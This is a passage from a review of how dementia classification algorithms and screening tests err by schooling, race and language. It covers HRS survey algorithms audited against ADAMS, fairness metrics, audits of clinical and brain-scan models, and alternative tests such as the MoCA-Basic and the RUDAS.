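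In their small study in retirement homes, Lima and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the Spanish speakers' answers into English before analysing them. Specificity was much lower there than the 83% measured on the original English test data. Translation may have removed or added signs of impairment, but the setting, participants and labels also differed.

Some acoustic signs of impairment may carry over between languages better than others. Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, compared five sets of recordings in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese. The average length of a speaker's pauses was among the 20 most useful features in four of the five sets. In English and Spanish, the useful measures of pitch mostly described how much it varied, while in Mandarin and Japanese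 they described where it fell within an octave.

Ikeuchi and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so they did not test whether a model that relies on pauses works in a new language. Their Japanese data contained only conversation and their Spanish data only reading aloud, which makes it hard to separate the effects of language and task. Pauses could also be misleading in people who speak English as a second language, because they may pause to search for a word even when their memory is healthy.

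## Audits of dementia algorithms in population surveys

Researchers who study dementia in whole populations rarely have a diagnosis for each person. The US Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews about 19,000 people over 50 every two years, too many for doctors to examine. Between 2001 and 2009, the Aging, Demographics, and Memory Study (ADAMS) examined 856 HRS participants aged 70 and over. Each assessment took three to four hours, and a panel of experts agreed on the diagnosis. For everyone else, researchers apply an algorithm to the ordinary HRS interview to estimate who has "probable dementia".

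The interview includes short tests, some of them from the MMSE. People try to remember ten words, subtract seven repeatedly, count backwards, give the date, and name a cactus and the president. They also say whether they have difficulty with daily activities such as dressing, shopping and managing money. If someone can't be interviewed, a relative or another proxy describes the person's memory and abilities.

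### How the algorithms classify people

The Langa-Weir rule applies fixed cutoffs to a total score, without adjusting for schooling or age. As *Estimates of the Association of Dementia With US Mortality Levels* describes, it adds up the points for immediate recall (10), delayed recall (10), serial sevens (5) and counting backwards (2). A total of 6 or less out of 27 counts as dementia, 7 to 11 as milder impairment and 12 or more as normal. Arithmetic alone can decide whether someone counts as impaired. A person who recalls four words immediately and three later, and counts backwards correctly, scores 9 with no correct subtractions and 14 with all five.

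According to *Performance of probable dementia classification in a European multi-country survey* (Klee, Langa and Leist, 2024), the rule's developers chose the cutoffs so that the share of HRS participants in each category matched the share in ADAMS. This makes the total number of cases plausible but doesn't ensure that the rule identifies the right people. If it wrongly flags 50 healthy people and misses 50 ill ones, the total is still correct.

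Other algorithms are statistical models fitted to the ADAMS diagnoses. The Hurd model uses age, sex, schooling, test answers, daily functioning and changes since the previous interview to estimate the probabilities of dementia, milder impairment and normal cognition. Auditors have usually counted people as having dementia if their estimated probability of it is above 50%. The Hudomiet model uses age, race, schooling and an unobserved level of cognitive ability, estimated from several interviews, to calculate a probability of dementia.

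Two newer models, Expert and LASSO, come from a project on racial disparities. Kim, Glymour and colleagues (2025), in *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia*, describe the Expert model as a logistic regression for which experts chose the inputs and some of the interactions between them. The LASSO model is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, often to zero. It has 56 inputs, including sociodemographic characteristics, health behaviour and social engagement, according to *An outcome‐wide analysis of the effects of diagnostic labeling of Alzheimer's disease*. Both models use a different probability threshold for each racial or ethnic group. The Health and Retirement Study (2024) publishes ready-made classifications from these two models and from a modified version of Hurd's model.

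### Errors by schooling and race

Before building the newer models, two of their developers worked with other researchers to compare five older algorithms on the same 760 ADAMS participants, 258 of whom had dementia. The five were Langa-Weir, Hurd, a cutoff rule by Herzog and Wallace, and regressions by Crimmins and by Wu.

| Algorithm | Uses schooling | False positives, no high school diploma | False positives, high school or more | Missed cases, no high school diploma | Missed cases, high school or more |
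|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langa-Weir | No | 30% | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| Herzog-Wallace | No | 7% | 0% | 50% | 43% |
| Wu | No | 22% | 4% | 19% | 26% |
| Crimmins | Yes, except for proxies | 32% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Hurd | Yes | 13% | 4% | 25% | 21% |

Among people without dementia, every algorithm wrongly flagged a larger share of those who had not finished high school. The Crimmins model uses schooling as a predictor and still had a gap of 21 percentage points, though the Hurd model's gap was only 9. Part of each gap may reflect a higher real risk among people with little schooling, since each algorithm applies the same threshold to everyone. Herzog-Wallace had the smallest gap, but it missed about half of all dementia cases.

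These false positive rates are much higher than in the general population. ADAMS oversampled people with low survey scores, so its participants without dementia included unusually many who do badly on such tests. Weighting the sample to represent Americans aged 70 and over lowered Langa-Weir's overall false positive rate from 17% to 3%, but large differences between groups remained.

The algorithms also wrongly flagged healthy Black and Hispanic participants more often than healthy white participants. In the unweighted data, Langa-Weir flagged 9% of healthy white participants, 39% of healthy Black participants and 29% of healthy Hispanic participants. For the Hurd model, the rates were 6%, 17% and 11%. Differences in schooling could explain part of the gap, but the researchers compared error rates by schooling and by race separately, so their results can't show how much.

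The algorithms did worse at finding new cases of dementia when the researchers tested them on 515 later assessments of ADAMS participants, which found 71. Langa-Weir's sensitivity fell from 75% to 41% and Hurd's from 77% to 39%, probably because dementia is milder when it first appears. Langa-Weir's false positive rate was still much higher for people without a high school diploma than for those with one (23% versus 3%), while Hurd's rates were close (5% and 3%).

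### Separate cutoffs for racial and ethnic groups

In *Development of Algorithmic Dementia Ascertainment for Racial/Ethnic Disparities Research* (2020), Gianattasio, Ciarleglio and Power tried to reduce the racial differences in accuracy. They looked for models whose sensitivity and specificity differed by no more than five percentage points between white, Black and Hispanic participants. A model also had to classify at least 80% of each group correctly and reach an overall sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 90%.

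Six models qualified, and the researchers recommended three: Expert, LASSO and Modified Hurd. These had a sensitivity of 77% to 83%, a specificity of 92% to 94% and an accuracy of 90% to 92%. Sensitivity differed between racial and ethnic groups by at most three percentage points, and specificity by at most five. When the researchers used the models to compare dementia prevalence between two groups, the prevalence ratios were within 1% to 10% of those based on clinical diagnoses.

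If a model flags too many healthy people in one group, its developers can set a group-specific cutoff, requiring a probability of, say, 40% instead of 25%, but they then miss more of that group's ill people. Beydoun, Tate and colleagues (2024), in *Poor sleep quality, dementia status and their association with all-cause mortality*, explain that the Expert model's developers chose its thresholds by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training a model on most of the data and testing it on the rest.

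Equal error rates by race don't imply equal error rates by schooling. In an invented example, two racial groups each have 1,000 healthy people, and separate cutoffs give both groups a false positive rate of 8%.

| Healthy people | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, long schooling | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| White, short schooling | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| Black, long schooling | 500 | 15 | 3% |
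| Black, short schooling | 500 | 65 | 13% |

An audit by race would find no gap in false positive rates, although in both racial groups the rate is ten percentage points higher for people with little schooling. Among people with equal schooling, the rates now also differ by race. Separate cutoffs for each combination of race and schooling could remove these differences, but each cutoff would be estimated from far fewer people.

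The ADAMS sample is already small when split into three groups. Of the 760 participants in the earlier comparison, 76 were Hispanic. The Langa-Weir algorithm detected 86% of Hispanic participants with dementia (95% confidence interval 67% to 100%). The true gap between groups could therefore be much larger than a measured gap of three percentage points. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026) advise caution about results for Hispanic people for this reason in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*.

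An error in a survey algorithm can also affect research on other data. Gianattasio and colleagues used the Expert model as the standard for judging dementia diagnoses in Medicare claims, and found that the claims missed half of the people the model classified as having dementia. The claims had fewer missed cases and fewer false positives among people educated beyond high school. The researchers suggest that these people may recognise and describe their symptoms better. But some of the apparent missed cases among people with less schooling may have been people without dementia whom the Expert model misclassified.

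### Distorted research on education and dementia

An algorithm with different error rates by schooling can create a link between schooling and dementia or exaggerate a real one. The share of a group that it classifies as having dementia is:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

If 10% of people had dementia regardless of schooling, then with the unweighted error rates above, Langa-Weir would classify 35% of people without a high school diploma as having dementia and 12% of the others. Dementia would seem about three times as common in the less schooled group. With the Hurd model, the figures would be 19% and 12%. The false gap would be smaller in the full HRS, where false positives are rarer, but in the same direction.

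Nam, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Classification Matters*, found that the choice of algorithm greatly affects estimates of risk. They followed HRS participants aged 70 and over who did not have dementia in 2010, and recorded when each of four algorithms first classified a person as having it, up to 2020. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates of new cases in two groups.

With the Langa-Weir algorithm, people who had finished high school developed dementia at 0.39 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.43). With the Hudomiet model, the ratio was 0.66 (0.56 to 0.78). In the same survey, the rate among people who had not finished high school was therefore 2.6 or 1.5 times as high, depending on the algorithm. The estimated ratio for Black compared with white participants ranged from 1.81 with the Expert model to 2.69 with Langa-Weir.

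The Langa-Weir algorithm produced the strongest association of dementia with both schooling and race, which fits its many false positives among less schooled and Black participants in ADAMS. Excluding people who already score below the cutoff does not fully remove this bias. A healthy person with little schooling may start at 8 points and on a bad day fall to 6, which is in the dementia range, while someone who starts at 16 is very unlikely to fall that low.

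The lowest estimate may still be wrong, though. The Hudomiet model uses schooling to predict dementia, so a study of schooling that relies on its output partly recovers a link the developers built in. If that link was too weak or too strong in the training data, the study's estimate will carry the same error. Nam and colleagues had no repeated clinical diagnoses to check the four results against.

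*Assessing the 10/66 dementia classification algorithm* compares five algorithms with clinical diagnoses. One is the 10/66 algorithm, which was intended for international comparisons and was retrained on ADAMS for the study. The retrained version had the highest sensitivity (87%) and specificity (93%), but all five algorithms overestimated the difference in dementia between education levels. The ADAMS sample was too small to show reliably which algorithm overestimated it most.

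Using several algorithms to classify dementia is a common safeguard against errors in any one of them. Power, Gianattasio and Ciarleglio (2020), in *Implications of the Use of Algorithmic Diagnoses or Medicare Claims*, found that risk estimates based on algorithms sometimes differed substantially from those based on clinical diagnoses. They recommended using several algorithms when no clinical diagnoses are available, as Garcia, Tarraf and colleagues (2026) did in *A Comparison of Dementia-Free Life Expectancy Estimates Across Competing Algorithmic Classifications*. Disagreement between algorithms is a useful warning, but if they all err in the same direction, their agreement is only weak evidence that the results are free of education bias.

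Educational bias could also distort trends in dementia prevalence. Later generations generally spent longer at school, so an algorithm that wrongly flags people with little schooling could show dementia becoming rarer even if its prevalence had not changed. *Generational Differences in Age-Specific Dementia Prevalence Rates* applies a model based on ADAMS to surveys in the United States, England and continental Europe. *Dementia and disadvantage in the USA and England* uses Hurd's method to compare dementia among white people in the two countries. Such studies have to assume that test answers relate to dementia in other school systems much as they did among 856 older Americans in the 2000s.

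### Combining a large survey with a small clinical sample

People who did not finish high school made up 51% of the ADAMS participants whom Nichols, Abd-Allah and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Use of multidimensional item response theory methods for dementia prevalence prediction*, compared with 34% in the HRS. But this category is so broad that it can hide the effects of having very little schooling.

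Kim and colleagues tried to make better use of a small sample with transfer learning, which trains a model on plentiful but less reliable labels and then adjusts it with a few better ones. Leist, Glymour and colleagues (2024) presented the first results in *Using Transfer Learning to Improve Algorithmic Dementia Classification*. The large dataset covered 6,630 HRS participants aged 70 and over, with labels from the Hurd model. The small one covered 2,388 participants in the Harmonized Cognitive Assessment Protocol (HCAP), which gave people about an hour of tests in 2016.

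The method has two steps. Here β stands for the weights that the model gives its inputs, and λ sets the strength of a penalty:

1. On the HRS data, find the weights β_HRS that minimise: prediction error + λ × sum of |β|
2. On the HCAP data, find the weights β that minimise: prediction error + λ × sum of |β − β_HRS|

The second penalty keeps each weight at its HRS value unless changing it improves the fit to the HCAP data enough. For people who answered for themselves, Kim and colleagues trained separate models for Black, Hispanic and white participants. The inputs included schooling in five bands, from less than six years to more than twelve.

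The next table compares the published Hurd model with the new one. The last two columns convert the paper's calibration figures into the actual risk of dementia among people to whom each model gives a 50% probability.

| Group | People with dementia in HCAP | AUC, Hurd | AUC, transfer learning | Actual risk at 50%, Hurd | Actual risk at 50%, transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 23% | 40% |
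| Hispanic | 18 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 24% | 48% |
| White | 155 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 46% | 45% |

The Hurd model greatly overestimated risk for Black and Hispanic participants near the usual threshold. Transfer learning removed much of this error but only slightly improved the ranking of people by risk. The two groups had only 23 and 18 cases, so even these gains are uncertain. Kim and colleagues trained the new model on random draws from the HCAP sample and tested it on the full sample, so many people were in both sets. This probably makes the model look better than it would on new people.

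HCAP's labels also differ in kind from the ADAMS diagnoses. Rules assign them by comparing each person's scores with those expected for their age, sex, schooling, race and ethnicity. A model trained on these labels learns that adjustment for demographics, which may hide some real risk along with the bias. The older models were trained on clinicians' diagnoses, so part of the new model's advantage may come from being tested on the kind of label it was trained on.

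Kim and colleagues didn't report errors by schooling, and HCAP would be a poor source of data on people with very little schooling. Among participants without dementia who answered for themselves, 0.2% of white people and 19% of Hispanic people had less than six years of school. A model can hardly learn the effect of limited schooling on white participants' answers, and it has few cases of dementia among Hispanic participants to learn from.

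### The European survey

The 2017 wave of the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) had no clinically examined subsample. Klee and colleagues therefore adapted the Langa-Weir algorithm to it, using data from 56,622 people aged 60 and over in 26 countries. Their rule flagged people who both recalled few words and reported difficulty with daily activities. They set a separate recall cutoff for each country so that the share of people below it matched an outside estimate of dementia prevalence in that country.

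About 2% of participants said that a doctor had diagnosed them with dementia, 61% fewer than the outside estimates implied. The adapted rule reduced this shortfall to 30%. Klee and colleagues concluded that the rule outperformed three machine-learning models, whose inputs included schooling. But the rule had an advantage in this test because the researchers set its cutoffs using the same outside estimates they later used to judge it.

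The machine-learning models were better at identifying people with a reported diagnosis, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.70 for the adapted rule. One of them, a logistic regression, also came closer to the expected number of cases, overestimating it by about 9% on average, but its errors varied more between countries. The other two greatly overestimated how common dementia was.

A cutoff for each country can adjust for differences in average recall between countries, but not for differences between people with more and less schooling in the same country. It also works poorly where average recall is low, because healthy people's scores are already near the bottom of the scale. The adapted rule missed the most cases in those countries.

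Klee and colleagues compared errors by country but not by schooling. They explained that the sample was too small and not diverse enough for comparisons within subgroups. Yet their test data included 591 people with a reported diagnosis and more than 11,000 with no more than lower secondary education, so a rough comparison by schooling should have been possible. But it would have been hard to interpret, because the labels were reported diagnoses and people with little schooling may be less likely to be diagnosed when they have dementia.

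## Audits of models built on clinical assessments, health records and brain scans

Models meant for clinics can use spinal fluid tests, years of medical records and brain scans, which provide much more information than a survey interview. Some use no MMSE or MoCA scores as inputs, but their errors can still differ by schooling because the diagnoses they learn from may depend partly on those scores. Most auditors have compared errors by race, sex or age, and few have compared them by schooling.

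### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two measures of fairness are common in these audits. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of people in every group. Equalized odds requires the model to have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. The two conflict when a disease is more common in one group than another.

In this invented example, dementia affects 100 of 1,000 people with long schooling and 200 of 1,000 people with short schooling.

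| Model | Flagged, long schooling | Flagged, short schooling | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 200 | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity of 80% and false positive rate of 10% in both groups | 170 | 240 | No | Yes |
| Ranks people perfectly and flags the top 150 in each group | 150 | 150 | Yes | No |

To reach demographic parity, the last model wrongly flags 50 healthy people with long schooling and misses 50 ill people with short schooling. Demographic parity is therefore a poor goal for a diagnostic model if the difference in disease is real. However, it doesn't depend on labels, so it can reveal a gap that biased diagnoses would hide. Equalized odds allows for different rates of disease, but an auditor can check it only as reliably as the labels allow. It also doesn't make a positive result equally trustworthy in every group. With the second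 model, 47% of the people flagged in the long-schooling group are ill, compared with 67% in the short-schooling group.

Auditors often express both measures as ratios, where 1 means equality. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest share flagged in any group divided by the highest. To get the equalized odds ratio, the widely used software Fairlearn divides the lowest sensitivity in any group by the highest, does the same for the false positive rate, and keeps the smaller result. Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. They took this "four-fifths rule" from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission because no threshold exists for dementia models.

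Ratios can mislead when errors are rare. False positive rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, which fails the rule, while rates of 40% and 50% give 0.8, which passes. Yet the group with the higher rate has 10 more false positives per 100 healthy people in the second case, compared with 1 more in the first.

### Comparisons by schooling

*Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025) describes two models built from NACC data on 1,957 people. One predicts how soon a person will develop dementia. The other predicts the course of their impairment, as measured by the Clinical Dementia Rating, starting with its severity at the first visit. The inputs include proteins in spinal fluid, a genetic risk factor, age, sex and years of schooling.

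| | Less schooling | More schooling |
|---|---|---|
| People | 699 | 1,258 |
| Average years of schooling | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Developed dementia during follow-up | 20.3% | 23.0% |
| Concordance of the dementia forecast | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Variance in starting severity explained | 30% | 44% |
| True starting severity within the predicted 95% range | 93.8% | 96.1% |

Concordance is the share of pairs in which the person who developed dementia sooner also had the higher predicted risk. It was almost the same in both groups, so the model ranked people about equally well within each. But concordance, like the AUC, can't show whether a shared cutoff would produce equal error rates.

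The gap between 30% and 44% is in predictions of how impaired people already were, not how fast they would decline. The model explained only about 6% of the variance in the rate of decline across the whole sample. Moayedikia and colleagues suggest that people with more schooling have a reserve that makes their later decline more consistent, but more consistent decline wouldn't explain a gap in predictions of starting severity.

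The gap could arise even if errors were no larger for people with less schooling, because the share of variance explained depends on how much severity varies within a group as well as on how wrong the predictions are. If the typical error were 1.5 points in both groups, a model would explain 44% of the variance in a group where severity had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but only 31% in a group where it was 1.8. The predicted ranges were slightly less reliable for people with less schooling, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

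It is also unclear whether the model's inputs included MMSE scores. The paper's formula for the inputs omits them, but its comparison with other methods lists the first MMSE and Clinical Dementia Rating scores among the inputs that all the methods shared. A simple linear regression explained 80% of the variance in starting severity, twice as much as the new model did. This suggests that only the simpler methods had those scores.

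Mu and colleagues compared three schooling groups: 15 years or fewer, 16 years, and 17 or more. They analysed video conversations with 39 people over 75, of whom 17 had normal cognition and 22 had MCI. Their models used facial expressions, voice, words and a pulse estimated from changes in skin colour, sometimes together with age, sex and schooling. One label was whether a person's MoCA score was above or below about 24, the median, though test scores weren't among the inputs. Clinicians supplied the other two, a diagnosis of MCI and a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0 or 0.5.

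To reduce bias, the researchers set a separate cutoff for each schooling group. This table shows the results for the best model for each label:

| Label | Equalized odds ratio, before and after | Demographic parity ratio, before and after | Fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Dementia Rating | 0.04 → 0.51 | 0.26 → about 0.6 | 0.44 |
| High or low MoCA score | 0.01 → 0.77 | 0.08 → 0.78 | 0.46 |
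| Diagnosis of MCI | about 0.2 → at least 0.9 | about 0.8 → at least 0.9 | 0.61 |

The models became fairer but lost most of their usefulness. For MCI diagnosis, the F1 score fell to 0.03, so the model correctly identified almost nobody with MCI. A model can satisfy both fairness measures perfectly by giving everyone the same answer.

The best model for MoCA scores used only age, sex and years of schooling and had an AUC of 0.65. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, so most of the model's limited accuracy came from sex and schooling. A model that relies on schooling will give different results to people with different amounts of it, which is consistent with the very low demographic parity ratio of 0.08.

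The study's eight models, which also predicted outcomes such as social isolation and neuroticism, showed more bias on average by schooling than by sex, age or diagnosis. But the sample is far too small to measure these ratios. If a fair model with a false positive rate of 30% were tested on three groups of six healthy people, at least one group would have no false positives in 31% of tests, which makes the ratio zero. The average ratio would be about 0.34, so a fair model would usually fail the four-fifths rule. Schooling was also the only trait with three groups instead of two, and the ratio of lowest to highest tends to fall as the number of groups rises. The study shows how much accuracy models can lose with separate cutoffs in a tiny sample, but it can't establish that the original models were biased.

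### Health records and socioeconomic status

Medical records rarely include years of schooling, so auditors sometimes estimate a person's socioeconomic status from their address. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, used two groups of people in Olmsted County, Minnesota. Their models used five years of records to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. The inputs were diagnosis codes, age, sex and whether a person had seen a doctor each year, and did not include test scores.

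The two groups' labels came from different sources. For 3,041 participants in a research study, a committee made the diagnoses after detailed cognitive tests, so test performance could influence the labels. For 19,572 people from the county's general records, the label was the first dementia code that a doctor entered, so someone with undiagnosed dementia would count as healthy.

Liu and colleagues measured status with a housing index, based on four facts about a person's home, and with national and state rankings of neighbourhood deprivation. They reported the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. These are the results for one of their four types of model, a random forest:

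| Sample and measure of status | Error rate, lower status | Error rate, higher status |
|---|---|---|
| Research study, housing | 31.8% | 29.4% |
| Research study, national ranking | 32.6% | 30.1% |
| Research study, state ranking | 36.3% | 27.8% |
| General records, national ranking | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| General records, state ranking | 26.4% | 24.8% |

The error rate was higher for people of lower status in every comparison here, but most of the gaps were only about two percentage points. The researchers report nearly all of these differences as statistically significant, which is hard to believe. They count the difference between 44.2% and 45.3% among men as significant, for example, although the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 12% to 67%. Their tests probably treated repeated resamples of the same people as independent data.

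The balanced error rate can also hide the pattern the MMSE tends to produce. If one group has 30% false positives and 10% missed cases, and another has 10% false positives and 30% missed cases, both have a balanced error rate of 20%. An audit that reports only this average can't show whether healthy people of lower status are more likely to get a false positive.

The measures of status often classified different people as disadvantaged. Of the 652 people with low status on the housing index, only 12% also had low status on the national neighbourhood ranking and 40% on the state ranking. When the researchers added artificial records to balance the training data by housing, the random forest's gap in error rates between status groups shrank on the housing index but grew on the national ranking, from 8% to 25% of the higher-status group's error rate. If two measures of status based on people's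 addresses can give such different results, neither is a safe substitute for years of schooling.

### Brain scans and race

People don't have to spell or subtract during a brain scan, so models that use only scans avoid one source of bias. The largest of these audits, *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026), used scans from 9,007 people, including 6,584 non-Hispanic white, 1,263 African American and 713 Hispanic participants. The inputs were the volumes of 144 brain regions, and the labels were clinical diagnoses of normal cognition or Alzheimer's-type dementia.

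To rule out an effect of unequal group sizes, the researchers selected 142 healthy people and 142 people with dementia from each of the three groups, with similar ages and the same share of women. A model trained only on white participants still had a miss rate about 15 percentage points higher in each of the other two groups than among white participants. Training on all three groups did not remove the gap.

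Ho and colleagues then tried a method called RegAlign, which learns from a small number of labelled scans from the underrepresented groups. It also brings the model's average predictions for ill people, and for healthy people, closer together across groups. These are the false negative rates for models trained on all three groups:

| Model | White | African American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
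| Ordinary model | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| With RegAlign | 10% | 15% | 11% |

The researchers interpret the original gaps as evidence that dementia affects the brain differently in different populations, but they did not match the groups on schooling. In the main cohorts they used, white people with dementia averaged 15.7 years of school, African American people with dementia 15.2 and Hispanic people with dementia 11.8.

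The reserve theory holds that people with more schooling can tolerate more brain damage before they show symptoms. If so, they will tend to have more visible shrinkage by the time of diagnosis, and a scan model would miss more of the patients with less schooling.

Alternatively, some of the patients the model missed may not have had dementia. African American and Hispanic people with a dementia diagnosis averaged about 18 on the MMSE, compared with 21 for white people. If the lower scores reflected more advanced illness, it should have been easier to detect on the scans. Some of these patients may have scored low partly because of schooling or language, and if those scores influenced the diagnosis, a model that found no disease could have been right. The audit can't settle this because it counts every disagreement with the diagnosis as the model's error. White and African American patients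 differed little in years of schooling, so years of schooling are a weak explanation for the gap in their scores, although the quality of schooling could still matter.

An earlier and smaller study, *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026), compared 2,541 white and 249 Hispanic participants. The researchers tried giving more weight to training scans that resembled those of the other group. When they trained on white participants this way, the two groups' false-positive rates differed by only 0.8 percentage points, but their rates of missed cases still differed by 11.2 points.

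Dementia was also more common among the Hispanic participants (46%) than among the white ones (36%). A model that made no mistakes would therefore have had a demographic parity ratio of 0.79 and failed the four-fifths rule.

### The groups that audits leave out

The next table shows which groups each study compared. It includes three more models from 2026. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) detects current dementia and predicts future cases from 20 routine measurements. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to choose and combine tests and write a diagnostic report. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) predicts which people with MCI will develop dementia within four years.

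| Study | People or cases | Test scores among inputs | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moayedikia and colleagues | 1,957 | Unclear | Sex, age, schooling |
| Mu and colleagues | 39 | No | Sex, age, schooling, diagnosis |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,041 and 19,572 | No | Sex, socioeconomic status |
| Ho and colleagues, larger study | 9,007 | No | Race and ethnicity |
| Ho and colleagues, smaller study | 2,790 | No | Ethnicity |
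| Ez-zizi and colleagues | 47,017 | MMSE | Sex, race, age |
| Hou and colleagues | 10,303 | Cognitive tests, where available | Race, age |
| Bondade | 741 | MMSE | Sex, race, ethnicity |

Of the seven studies from 2026, only the one with 39 participants compared people by schooling, and none compared them by language. The three models that take cognitive test scores as inputs are most directly exposed to the tests' bias, but their developers checked only some combination of race, ethnicity, sex and age. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for education, language or socioeconomic status.

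Race can't stand in for schooling, because people of the same race differ greatly in how long they went to school. In the main cohorts used by Ho and colleagues, racial and ethnic group accounted for only about 3% of the variation in years of schooling among healthy people and 4% among people with dementia. Equal error rates by race can therefore hide large gaps by schooling, as in the invented example for survey algorithms. In the Minnesota research study, about 99% of participants were white, so an audit by race would have had too few people of other races to compare them with.

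An audit can also find no disparity because it is too small to detect one. In ADNI data, Bondade found that the share of missed cases differed by at most 9.2 percentage points between groups. Bondade reports no statistically significant disparity because the confidence intervals overlapped, but warns that several racial groups had fewer than 30 people. About a third of the sample developed dementia, so a group of 30 would include roughly ten cases. If the model missed two of them, the false negative rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to distinguish a fair model from a very unfair one.

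Larger groups wouldn't help if nearly everyone in them had many years of schooling. Bondade's participants averaged 16 years, with a standard deviation of just under three. If schooling followed a bell curve, only about two of the 741 people would have had eight years or fewer. ADNI's usual minimum MMSE score also excluded most of the people whom the test most often misclassifies. A lack of people with little schooling also weakens the finding of similar concordance by Moayedikia and colleagues, whose less schooled group averaged 12.5 years and included nobody with fewer than six.

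The data Hou and colleagues used include a Chinese hospital cohort with a much wider range of schooling. Its patients with Alzheimer's disease averaged 11.2 years of schooling and its healthy participants 15.4. Only 20 participants were healthy, too few to estimate a false positive rate for any schooling group. The paper gives no schooling figures for two of the other five cohorts, which together include about a fifth of all the cases.

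Ez-zizi and colleagues had a better opportunity to examine education bias, because their model uses both the MMSE score and years of schooling. It classifies each patient using the 100 most similar patients in its data. For a healthy person with four years of school and a low score, most of those 100 would be people with the same score but much more schooling. Such people are more likely to be ill, so the model could easily produce a false positive.

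The researchers could probably have tested for this with a rough comparison by schooling, using data they already had. The 31,079 people without dementia at their first visit averaged 15.5 years of school, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A bell curve with those values would put about 300 of them at eight years or fewer. An auditor needs about 200 healthy people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 20%.

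## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

An education correction or a group-specific cutoff changes how people interpret a score, but not the test's questions. Researchers have also tried replacing questions, weighting them differently, scoring performance by computer, and training models on labels that depend less on schooling.

### Replacing the school-like questions in the MoCA

The MoCA-Basic is a version of the MoCA for people with little or no schooling. It leaves out the clock-drawing and cube-copying tasks. People list fruits instead of words that begin with F, solve an everyday problem instead of repeatedly subtracting seven, and alternate between numbers and dots instead of numbers and letters.

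In *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment—Basic*, Julayanont, Tangwongchai and colleagues (2015) tested this version of the MoCA on 85 people in Bangkok, all with less than five years of school. A physician who didn't know the scores judged 42 to have MCI and 43 to be healthy, based mainly on interviews with each person and a caregiver. When a score of 24 or below counted as impaired, the test had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 86%.

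Scores did not differ significantly by literacy. Healthy people who could not read averaged 26.3, and those who could averaged 26.6. But these averages include added points. Raw scores still rose with schooling despite the new questions, so the researchers added one point for people with less than four years of school and another for those who could not read. Without these points, healthy people who could not read would have averaged roughly 24.3 to 25.3, close to the cutoff.

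The study included only seven healthy people who could not read. If the test had wrongly flagged one of them, the false positive rate would have been 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 58%. One of the researchers, Nasreddine, owns the copyright to the MoCA.

*Validity of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment–Basic (MoCA-B) in a Dutch Memory Clinic* (Kessels, van Bergen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of 139 people, reports encouraging results without adding points for schooling. With almost the same cutoff as in Bangkok, the test detected 89% of people with MCI and cleared 91% of healthy people. The correlation between scores and education level was only 0.11 and could easily be due to chance. However, nobody in the sample had four years of school or fewer, so the study can't show whether the test works for the people it was designed for.

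Researchers who use the MoCA-Basic still adjust for schooling. *Carotid plaque burden and hemodynamic alterations are associated with domain-specific cognitive impairment* reports that the official instructions are to add at most two points for little schooling and illiteracy. *Correlation between Vegetable and Fruit Intake and Cognitive Function in Older Adults*, a Chinese survey, counted scores as low if they were below 18 for people with six years of school or fewer, and below 21 for people with 7 to 12 years.

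Replacing a question can change the difficulty of a test. In an Indian survey described in *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, people who can read follow a written command, while those who can't are asked to copy the examiner, for example by closing their eyes for three seconds. Copying a gesture is probably easier than understanding a sentence, so the two tasks may not detect illness equally well.

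### Comparing the RUDAS with the MMSE

The Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) is a 30-point test developed in a multiethnic Australian population. People taking it remember a list, identify parts of the body, alternate hand movements, copy a cube, explain how they would cross a busy street, and name members of a category. They don't have to read, write, subtract or give the date.

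The RUDAS seems to reduce language and cultural bias. eCALD's *Culturally appropriate cognitive screening tools* summarises a 2009 comparison of 151 older people in which cultural and linguistic background affected MMSE scores but not RUDAS scores. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Swedish Version of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination* (Torkpoor, Frolich and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among 117 people at memory clinics in Sweden, foreign-born and Swedish-born patients differed significantly on the MMSE but not on the RUDAS.

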